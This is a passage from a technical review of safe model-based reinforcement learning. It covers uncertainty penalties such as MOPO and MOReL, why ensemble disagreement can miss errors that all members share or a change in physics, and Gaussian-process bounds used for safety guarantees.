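$$J_r(\pi,\hat P) - J_r(\pi,P) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s_{t+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)\Big],$$

where $V$ is the policy's true value function. The outer average runs over states that the policy visits in the model, so errors elsewhere do not matter for this policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inner difference is at most $H$ times the total variation distance between the two models at that state and action. Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than this distance. With $\lambda = \gamma H$, it follows that

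$$J_r(\pi,P) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed in the learned model. The penalised return is therefore a lower bound on the real return, so a policy with a high penalised return must also have a high real return.

Yu and colleagues also limit how much the agent loses by being cautious. Let $\epsilon(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ over the policy's rollouts in the model. If training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return, then

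$$J_r(\hat\pi,P) \ge \max_\pi\big\{J_r(\pi,P) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)\big\}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount. The model should be accurate in the states that the data-collecting policy visited, so the new policy should be nearly as good as that one.

Both results need $u$ to bound the true error at every state and action. The implementation does not meet this condition: it sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This choice is also odd given the decomposition above, because the standard deviation comes from the aleatoric part. Loose gravel would receive a large penalty even if the model had learned the gravel's randomness perfectly. *Survival Instinct in Offline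 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the theory behind MOPO and MOReL also assumes a known reward function, whereas MOPO's networks predict the reward.

The user chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$. For an effective horizon of 100, the theoretical weight is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 per step subtracts 0.99 from the reward, almost cancelling a reward of 1. A smaller weight makes the method less conservative, but the penalised return is then no longer a proven lower bound. Testing several weights on the real machine would show which works best, but would give up much of the benefit of learning from recorded data.

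Here is how the penalty affects a choice between two plans:

| Plan | Predicted return | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| B, if the ensemble signals a large error | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| B, if it does not | 14 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

With a penalty of 6 on plan B, the planner picks A. If the ensemble gives B a penalty of only 0.5, the planner picks B, whatever B's true value is. If that value is 3, the supposed lower bound of 13.5 is too high by 10.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's premise is false in this case.

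Tuning the weight helps only in the first case. Reducing $\lambda$ by 30% lowers the penalties to 0.35 and 4.2, enough to switch the planner from A to B. But if both plans have the same penalty, even a very large $\lambda$ lowers both scores equally, so B always stays ahead by 4.

### Ending the rollout in a penalty state

Kidambi and colleagues divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives the worst possible reward, $-R$, at every later step. A policy trained in this pessimistic model learns to stay in the known region.

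If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and the distribution of starting states is known, the pessimistic model cannot overrate any policy by much:

$$J_{\text{pess}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi,P) + 2R\,H(H-1)\,\alpha.$$

This is the original simulation lemma with the model's worst error anywhere replaced by its worst error in the known region. It improves on the original because the model can be arbitrarily bad outside that region. The model must still be very accurate within the region, since with $H = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the pessimistic model may overestimate a policy's value by up to $19.8R$.

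The agent may also miss good policies that pass through unknown states. If the best policy first enters an unknown state after $T$ steps, missing it can reduce the return by up to $2RH\gamma^T$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 60% of the full range of returns for $T = 50$ and 5% for $T = 300$. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recorded data can do much better.

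The practical version labels a state-action pair known if the largest distance between any two of the four networks' predictions is below a tunable threshold. Agreement between the networks does not prove that their error is below $\alpha$, so this version loses the guarantee. HALT also exists only in the model, so nothing stops the real robot if it drifts into an unknown state.

Unlike this hard boundary, MOPO's penalty lets the agent take a few uncertain steps to reach states with higher reward. This can help when the unfamiliar stretch is short and harmless, but the agent may make the same trade when the stretch contains a hazard such as a ledge.

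### What the penalties gain and cost

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, mostly from simulated robots. The datasets cover three robots and range from random movements to a mixture that includes expert behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Averaged over six training runs, MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, with a mean score of 36.7 against 23.5. A policy trained to imitate the data scored 25.1. Some of the gaps between methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

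A cleaner test changes only the penalty. It uses two D4RL datasets and two tasks that require the robot to leave the recorded behaviour. In one task, a cheetah whose data shows running must also jump. In the other, a four-legged "ant" whose data shows running straight ahead must run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns.

| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
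|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

The penalty had almost no effect on the first task but a large effect on the two new tasks, where the planner has more opportunity to exploit the model's errors. The last row uses the simulator to calculate the model's actual error, which a real robot could not do. Using the actual error improved the running score by 9% but did no better at jumping than the predicted standard deviation, so a better error estimate does not always produce a better policy.

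A penalty also cannot supply knowledge missing from the data. MOPO's ant ran at 45 degrees almost as well as the best run in its data, but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same learning algorithm in an unprotected model. The unprotected version at first did about as well as several earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. This would be expected if the policy gradually learned to exploit the model. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its predicted return never rose far above its real return.

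Caution lowered performance most clearly on a D4RL dataset that mixes expert and weaker movements of a one-legged hopping robot. Imitation scored 111.9, MBPO 56.0 and MOPO only 23.7, so adding the penalty more than halved MBPO's score. According to the theorem, MOPO should do nearly as well as any policy with a small total penalty, and imitation's score shows that the data contained an excellent one. The error estimate, the penalty's weight or the training procedure must have been at fault. The problem does not seem to be limited to this robot. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies MOPO to drug dosing, notes that the method often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data includes it.

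MOReL scored 108.7 on the same hopping data and averaged 64.4 over the 12 datasets. Its advantage over MOPO may not come from HALT, because the two systems also use different networks and learning algorithms. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOReL's pessimistic model and MOPO's penalty into one framework, so researchers can combine them and compare their effects more directly.

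These benchmarks measure reward. A fall often lowers the reward, so they provide some indirect evidence about safety, but they do not measure how often a policy exceeds a separate limit on constraint cost.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

An agent that can still gather data may need to visit uncertain states to improve its model, which is a reason not to penalise uncertainty. MACURA, the algorithm introduced in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), therefore ends a rollout when disagreement within the ensemble passes a threshold, and discards the uncertain step. This keeps the policy from learning from doubtful predictions without reducing its reward for approaching them. MACURA otherwise resembles MBPO, with rollouts of up to ten steps.

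The supporting theorem bounds the gap between imagined and real returns by the model's worst error inside the trusted region, added up over the rollout. The theorem requires the rollout to stop when either the imagined or the real trajectory leaves that region. The real trajectory is unknown during imagination, so the algorithm checks only the imagined one and relies on the two staying close.

MACURA's threshold is also relative to the ensemble's own disagreement. The algorithm starts rollouts from real states, takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement after one step, averages this over training and multiplies it by a tunable factor. If the networks underestimated their errors everywhere by the same proportion, the threshold would shrink with the estimates and the algorithm would accept the same rollouts.

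MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots tested. On a humanoid, a threshold that was too loose made learning unstable, as expected from model exploitation, but so did one that was too strict. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that, in the strict case, very short rollouts gave the policy too narrow a range of experience.

Longer rollouts need another change. If a rollout switches networks at every step, the networks' disagreement adds noise to the prediction, and this noise accumulates. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, which removes this noise. When the prediction is a single number, let $K$ be the aleatoric share of the total variance. Infoprop moves each sampled prediction towards the ensemble's average, keeping only a fraction $K$ of the deviation, and adds just enough noise to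 restore the aleatoric variance. For the sliding robot, $K$ is 0.71 on the dry floor and 0.11 on the wet one. A low $K$ means the sample carries little information about what would really happen. Infoprop stops the rollout when too much information has been lost, either in one step or over the rollout so far.

On the hopping robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO. The method assumes that, inside the trusted region, the ensemble has negligible bias and does not underestimate the real randomness. Training on a simulated humanoid was unstable, probably because of how the policy learned from the longer rollouts.

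The approach also works on hardware. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving, and that the approach clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model.

### Pessimism about constraint costs

A penalty on the reward does not enforce a safety limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. For a constraint cost between 0 and 1 per step, the argument behind MOPO gives an upper bound instead:

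$$J_c(\pi,P) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c_t+\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

A planner that keeps the right side below $d$ respects the limit, again if $u$ bounds the true error. Working systems usually use a simpler form of pessimism. LAMBDA (2022) considers several plausible world models and trains its policy against a pessimistic estimate of the cost. SafeDreamer (2024) adds a cost limit to the Dreamer approach and searches with a constrained form of the cross-entropy method. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that this search treats the predicted costs as exact.

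SPOWL trains an ensemble of cost predictors, takes the highest prediction at each step of a plan, and adds these up. Suppose five predictors put the chance that the car touches a tyre at 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The average, 0.048, would pass a limit of 0.05, but the highest value would not. But SPOWL uses only one network to predict the next latent state. If that network wrongly predicts that the car misses the tyre, all five cost predictors receive the same harmless-looking state. For costs beyond the planning horizon, SPOWL uses the ensemble's average, so it is not pessimistic there.

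SPOWL also compares each plan with a separately trained safe policy. It carries out the plan's first action only if the action's estimated reward is at least as high as the safe policy's and its estimated cost is no higher. Latyshev and colleagues report almost no violations across a range of simulated control tasks. Because both comparisons use learned estimates, an error that favours the plan can go undetected.

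*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the ensemble to train a safety filter. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, treats leaving the region where the model's uncertainty is low as a failure, just like a crash. In imagined rollouts, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and stays within this region, and a large negative reward when either condition fails. A further term discourages blocking more actions than necessary. The algorithm then gathers real data with the filter in place and retrains the model. As the low-uncertainty region grows, the next filter can allow more actions.

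Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that must balance a pole while moving to the edge of its permitted range, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods it was compared with. On the cart task, it had at most one failure per run. These counts exclude any failures during the collection of the initial dataset.

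An Infoprop agent with no safety filter, one of the three, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR also stopped improving on the walker, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the region where the model is certain is hard to expand in many dimensions. They add that the filter keeps the real system safe only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout that region. Dyna-SAuR has no proof of this, whereas the related filter UPSi and the method of Vignola and colleagues aim for formal guarantees.

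## When ensemble members agree and are all wrong

Penalising disagreement protects against model exploitation only if the networks disagree where the model is badly wrong. Networks trained on the same data with the same architecture and inputs can all make the same mistake, in which case the penalty stays low despite the error.

### How networks come to share an error

Return to the five networks that predict how far a robot slides after braking, and suppose that their inputs do not show whether the floor is wet. On a wet floor they make the same predictions as on a dry one, which average 1 metre, but the robot really slides 1.6 metres. If $f$ is the true value and $\bar\mu$ the average of the $N$ predictions, then

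$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\mu_i-f)^2 \;=\; (\bar\mu-f)^2 \;+\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error of their average prediction, which nobody can calculate without knowing $f$, and the last term is their disagreement. Here the average squared error is 0.364, and disagreement accounts for 0.004 of it, or about 1%.

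Training can also produce a shared error when no input is missing. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates sharply on the left, where the data has almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is heavy. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, kept the networks from following the oscillations. The networks disagreed little on the left, although their fit there was clearly wrong. Their predicted variance rose instead, so the shared error looked like randomness in the data. Where there is data, predicted variance can therefore include errors that all the networks share, which may partly explain why MOPO's penalty works even though it uses predicted variance instead of disagreement.

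Errors in the data are another cause. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports one in the public training data for a navigation task called Wall. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record a move of one. DINO-WM learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The planner, which used the cross-entropy method, exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search but 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Penalising disagreement among five predictors raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 61%, and correcting the stored positions raised it to 82%. Some of the exploiting actions lay outside the range of the training data, where networks tend to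 disagree, which may explain why the penalty recovered about half of the lost performance.

Searching over many plans makes shared errors matter more. Suppose a planner picks the best of 1,000 equally good plans, each network's score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5. With one network, the chosen plan's score is too high by $3.2\sigma$ on average. Averaging five networks reduces this to $2.5\sigma$, but averaging infinitely many reduces it only to $2.3\sigma$, because the shared part of the error remains. A disagreement penalty does not help here, because under these assumptions the spread of the networks' scores is independent of their average, so the networks disagree no more about the chosen plan, on average, than about any other.

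Errors that all the networks share often grow alongside their individual errors in unfamiliar situations, so penalising disagreement does help. But the penalty mainly removes plans that only some networks overrate, and the search then favours the remaining plans that all of them overrate.

### Ranking predictions by their error

A planner could use ensemble disagreement to rank predictions by their error, to bound the error, or to detect that the world has changed. Each use needs its own evidence, because disagreement can rank errors correctly and still be far smaller than the errors themselves, or work well until conditions change.

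The evidence for ranking is strongest in models that predict physical quantities. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several penalties with the model's true error on two simulated robots. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on data from other policies. In another, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked some of those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error.

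| Penalty | Cheetah, other policies | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
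| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The best penalty combines the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the variance. The last two penalties, which earlier algorithms used in other settings, are nearly useless on the cheetah robot. Even the good penalties lost about 0.2 on the cheetah when the policies exploited the model, which is when penalties matter most for planning.

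Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties were better at identifying large model errors than at identifying points far from the data. This is often an advantage, because a model can be accurate in places the data does not cover. The choice of penalty also affects performance. A single setting for all 12 datasets, using the whole-ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted weight, scored 43% higher on average than MOPO tuned separately for each robot and dataset.

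For models that predict image features, the results depend more on the actions. Vakalis tested five PreJEPA predictors with different random starting parameters. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, disagreement among the predictors ranked the error in predicting future features with a correlation of 0.678. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up, the ranking got worse as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the policy's.

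An obvious correction is to add a measure of distance from the training data. An equal mixture of disagreement and distance ranked PreJEPA's errors slightly better than disagreement alone. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting, to two other model families. The correlation fell from 0.776 for disagreement alone to 0.756 for the mixture with TD-MPC2, and from 0.417 to 0.388 with LeWorldModel. Both tests used the same cheetah task and the same formula, so another correction might transfer. But a correction developed on one model needs new tests before it is used on another.

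A larger study had more favourable results. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. One of their three warning signals is the spread among predictions that a single model generates from different random noise. All three signals tracked the real error of the rollouts on about 9,000 held-out sequences. The errors were concentrated where the training data was sparse, and Hansen and Wang conclude that such failures result mainly from poor data coverage. However, the sequences came from the training tasks, so the physics had not changed. The signals also needed a correction for movement, because fast-moving scenes raised them whether or not the model was unreliable.

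Khan and Šiljak measured how well ensemble disagreement ranks errors as predictions get longer. They trained three DINO-WM predictors on the block-pushing task, along with a separate readout that recovers the block's position from the encoded image, so they could measure error in pixels instead of distances between features. One step ahead, disagreement ranked the physical error with a correlation of 0.56, or 0.41 after they controlled for how far the block moved. Within an imagined rollout, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15.

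Pooling all the steps of a rollout hides this decline. Error and disagreement both grow with time, so ranking the pooled errors by step number works as well as ranking them by disagreement. But a planner usually compares plans of the same length, and step number doesn't help with that.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

In recurrent latent models, disagreement can shrink while the error grows. Berger and colleagues studied two versions of the recurrent state-space model on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. For each run, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state and a decoder to recover the positions of the robot's body parts. They then used the model to generate 50-step rollouts from the starting states with the lowest and highest disagreement, and carried out the same actions in the simulator.

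The gap between the imagined and real body positions grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Ensemble disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting state was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the gap kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the model's predictions drift. The training data covers these states well, so the networks' predictions agree there. If a robot is about to fall, for example, the rollout may drift back to ordinary running. The later predictions are then reasonable for a running robot, but the real robot has fallen.

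A trained agent spends much of its time doing the task well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the predicted rewards were systematically too high. When the model received a new observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. Dreamer agents train their policies in rollouts without new observations, so they could learn from these inflated rewards. The study did not test whether this made the policies worse.

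By contrast, when an ensemble over physical states started from an unfamiliar state on a similar cheetah task, its predictions became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly, so a stopping rule could have ended the rollout. The comparison rests on plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative evidence.

Summing disagreement over the whole rollout, as Infoprop does with lost information, would preserve an early warning when the rollout starts from an unfamiliar state. It would help less with rollouts from familiar states, because their error grew without any rise in disagreement. The attractor may also be specific to recurrent models. In Khan and Šiljak's DINO-WM ensemble, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but by then it was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

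### Why disagreement does not bound the error

MOPO's guarantee needs an error estimate that is never smaller than the true error. But by the identity above, the networks' disagreement is never larger than their average squared error and can be far smaller. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical applications, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

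Disagreement does not even capture all of the variation in predictions. When networks train on the same dataset and differ only in their random seeds, their disagreement shows how much the result depends on the seed, but not how much it would change with a new sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variation by training networks on 20 separate datasets with ten seeds each, and found that the ordinary ensemble underestimated it. Resampling a single dataset, as probabilistic ensembles do, reduces this gap but did not close it in their experiments.

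An engineer could multiply the ensemble's disagreement by a factor large enough to cover the errors on test data. This works only while the ratio of error to disagreement stays about the same. When Khan and Šiljak gave their models unusual action sequences, the physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. A factor chosen for ordinary actions would therefore have had to more than double to cover the larger errors.

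### Detecting a changed world

Changes in the physics are even harder to detect. Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of simulated rollouts with identical starting states and actions, and changed the world partway through one rollout in each pair. The models predicted one step ahead from the last three real frames, so their inputs could include evidence of the change. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout. The observed residual is the difference between the prediction and the encoding of the actual next frame.

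| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the physical error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. A multiplier chosen to match disagreement to error on the normal floor would need to be 3.6 times larger on the slippery floor. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when the researchers changed the lighting but not the physics.

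No model could have predicted the shove, but ensemble disagreement did not increase afterwards either. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts, went off in 3% of rollouts two steps after the shove and in 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor. An alarm based on the observed residual detected 85% of the shoves.

Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more. The block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so movement alone would have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the fall in disagreement was even clearer.

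They explain the results by how each change affects the model's inputs. New lighting produces unfamiliar images, and networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A slippery floor leaves the images looking familiar but changes what happens next. The networks have all learned how things move on the original floor, so they agree on a prediction that is now wrong.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, report a similar failure with a simulated car. They trained a DreamerV3 model on ordinary driving and then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. But the difference between the predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as the car entered the zone.

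Disagreement does rise under some physical disturbances. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When a sudden jerk could have thrown the tomato out, a safety filter based on disagreement prevented many of the failures, probably because the jerk was an unusual action and actions are among the model's inputs. The filter did much worse when the camera images arrived late, since old images still resemble the training data.

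### Removing the block's motion

Low disagreement on the slippery floor could mean that the encoded images contain no sign of the change, or that the predictor does not use it. Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the same encoded frames to tell slippery-floor sequences from normal ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The frames therefore contained some evidence of the change, although the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up rather than how it slid.

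The researchers then altered the predictor's inputs, which are three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions. The numeric inputs don't describe the block's motion, so the predictor can only infer it by comparing frames. In one version, the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes the motion but keeps the scene. In another, they took the earlier frames from a different rollout.

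Removing the motion barely changed the errors. On the slippery floor, where the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three frames, the error fell by 2.5% for the publicly released DINO-WM model and rose by 2% to 3% for the three newly trained predictors. Using frames from another rollout raised the errors by 6% to 65% across the tests on both floors. The predictors therefore use the content of the earlier frames but almost no information about how the block moved between them.

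The cause is the training data, which contains only one level of friction. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action are almost enough to predict the next frame. Training therefore does little to make the predictor use the block's past motion. A larger or more varied ensemble would not help if none of its members use that motion.

These results come from one model on one task, and the three predictors had only about 5% of the released model's training. More training could change how much they disagree and how often the alarms go off. But the released model was just as insensitive to motion, so short training did not cause the omission.

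### Other ways to catch a shared error

Khan and Šiljak suggest predictors that infer properties such as friction from how objects have recently responded. Training on many levels of friction would probably fix this example, but the same gap would remain for anything else that does not vary in the training data. Berger and colleagues also propose a different architecture, because they suspect that the attractor comes from how recurrent models learn their latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot remove it. Neither group has tested its proposed architecture.

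Bayesian methods replace the ensemble with a probability distribution over the network's parameters, while evidential methods train a single network to output its own uncertainty. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds an evidential estimate to TD-MPC2 and reports that, in a simulated car-navigation task, it detects unfamiliar situations markedly better than stochastic ensembles do. Jiménez and colleagues argue that both approaches leave out shared bias because, like ensembles, they lack access to the true function. Unfamiliar inputs are also the case that ensembles handle best, so detecting them better does not show that a method would detect a slippery floor.

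Tian and colleagues test whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states the model predicts for it. A small network estimates the total action needed to connect each pair of predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match. On the Wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76% without correcting the labels, compared with 61% from penalising ensemble disagreement. The check brought no significant gain for planners that seldom lost a good plan during the search, and with one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. It works before the robot acts, but it uses only the model's predictions, so it cannot detect that the floor has changed.

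Comparing predictions with observations can reveal an error that all the members share, and the observed residual responded in both slippery-floor experiments. But in a noisy environment the residual is large even for a perfect model, so an alarm needs a threshold that allows for ordinary randomness. The residual is also available only after the action. Cao and Bansal use it to make a safety filter more cautious, and they describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

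The delay can make a crash unavoidable. The robot driving at a wall starts to brake 1.125 metres away, the right distance for a dry floor. On the wet floor it needs 1.41 metres to stop, so it is already too close to the wall when it first slows down less than predicted. To learn about the floor in time, the robot would have to test its brakes while it still had room to stop.

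## Guarantees that assume calibrated error bounds

Comparing predictions with observations reveals a model error only after the robot has acted on the prediction. Ruling out a crash beforehand requires a bound on the model's error that also holds in states the robot has not visited. With such a bound, researchers can adapt the proofs for exact models by having the planner accept a policy only if it meets the safety requirement under every transition model the bound allows.

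### Counting transitions

In a world with finitely many states, the error bound comes from counting transitions. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) estimates each transition probability by its frequency in past runs. After $N$ trials of an action in a state, each estimate is off by at most $\sqrt{Z/N}$ with high probability, where $Z$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the world and the number of runs. The algorithm adds a penalty proportional to this error to the constraint cost, so a policy's computed cost is at least its true cost when the error bounds hold. The agent must also know one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. It repeats this policy until the penalty is small enough, then uses a linear programme to find the best policy whose computed cost meets the limit. With probability at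 least $1-\delta$, every policy it runs keeps the expected cost within the limit.

The surcharge shrinks slowly. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a billion runs of ten steps each, in a world with 20 states and four actions, the surcharge for an action falls below 0.1 per step only after about 146 million trials of that action in the same state and at the same point in a run. Counting does not work for a real machine with continuous positions and speeds, because it almost never returns to exactly the same state.

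### Learning from similar states

A Gaussian process gets around this by using observations from similar states. Engineers supply a prior estimate $\mu$ of the dynamics and a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which sets how strongly the estimate's error at one state-action pair $z$ should resemble its error at another pair $z'$. After $n$ runs, the updated estimate and its standard deviation are

$$\begin{aligned}
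\mu_n(z) &= \mu(z) + \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu),\\
\sigma_n^2(z) &= k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(z).
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}_n(z)$ contains the kernel values between $z$ and each recorded pair, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the kernel values among the recorded pairs. The difference $\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu$ is the observed outcomes minus the prior estimate, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

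Suppose engineers want to learn a correction to their formula for a robot's stopping distance. Before any test, the expected correction is zero at every speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. In one test at 1.5 metres per second, where the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the robot slides 0.3 metres further than the formula predicts. At that speed, the expected correction becomes 0.27 metres and its standard deviation falls to 0.095 metres. At a speed where the kernel gives a correlation of 0.5, the expected correction becomes 0.135 metres and its standard deviation falls to 0.26 metres. At an uncorrelated speed, they stay at zero and 0.3 metres.

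The standard deviation is not yet a guarantee, because it describes functions drawn at random, whereas the robot's dynamics are one fixed function. A lemma that Vignola and colleagues use closes this gap. It assumes a known bound $B$ on the norm of $f-\mu$, the difference between the true dynamics and the prior estimate. The norm is large if this difference takes large values or changes sharply between points that the kernel treats as similar. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics then always lie within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the estimate, where

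$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ observations could provide about the function. In the braking example, with $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is 5.2 after the single test. The guaranteed range for the correction at 1.5 metres per second is therefore 0.27 ± 0.49 metres.

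Data can show that $B$ is too small but not that it is large enough, because however many speeds the engineers test, the brakes could behave differently in a narrow range between two of them. The bound therefore has to come from physics or other prior knowledge. The lemma also assumes a single fixed function of the measured state, so the guarantee no longer holds if the floor becomes wet and the sensors don't detect it. An undetected change like this also makes an ensemble unreliable.

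### The assumptions behind SBSRL

The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, turns this lemma into a guarantee for a whole learning process. The cost function is given, and the theory makes five assumptions:

1. The noise at each step is independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation $\sigma_w$ throughout.
2. The prior estimate, the kernel and the bound $B$ are known and correct.
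3. At least one policy meets the safety limit with a margin $\Delta$ to spare under every transition function that the prior bound allows.
4. The prior estimate and the kernel change gradually from one state-action pair to the next.
5. The information gain grows slowly enough that $\gamma_N^3/N$ tends to zero as the number of observations $N$ increases.

The safety theorem needs the first three assumptions. The last two, which common kernels satisfy, matter only for showing that the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy. The third is harder to satisfy for some machines than for others. A parked car may satisfy it by staying where it is, but a drone already in the air cannot.

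### Planning against sampled dynamics

Ideally, the planner would find the highest cost of a policy over all transition functions within the error bounds. There are infinitely many such functions, and the problem is generally intractable. SBSRL instead draws $M$ complete functions at random from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. If $M$ is large enough, at least one sample is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the planner doesn't need to identify which one.

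The required number follows from the chance $p$ that a single sample is this close. Let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere; $\phi(\zeta)$ is called the small-ball exponent. The true dynamics may differ from the prior estimate by a function of norm up to $B$, which adds $B^2/2$ to the exponent. The sample must also be close in all $d_x$ state variables at once, so

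$$p \ge e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}.$$

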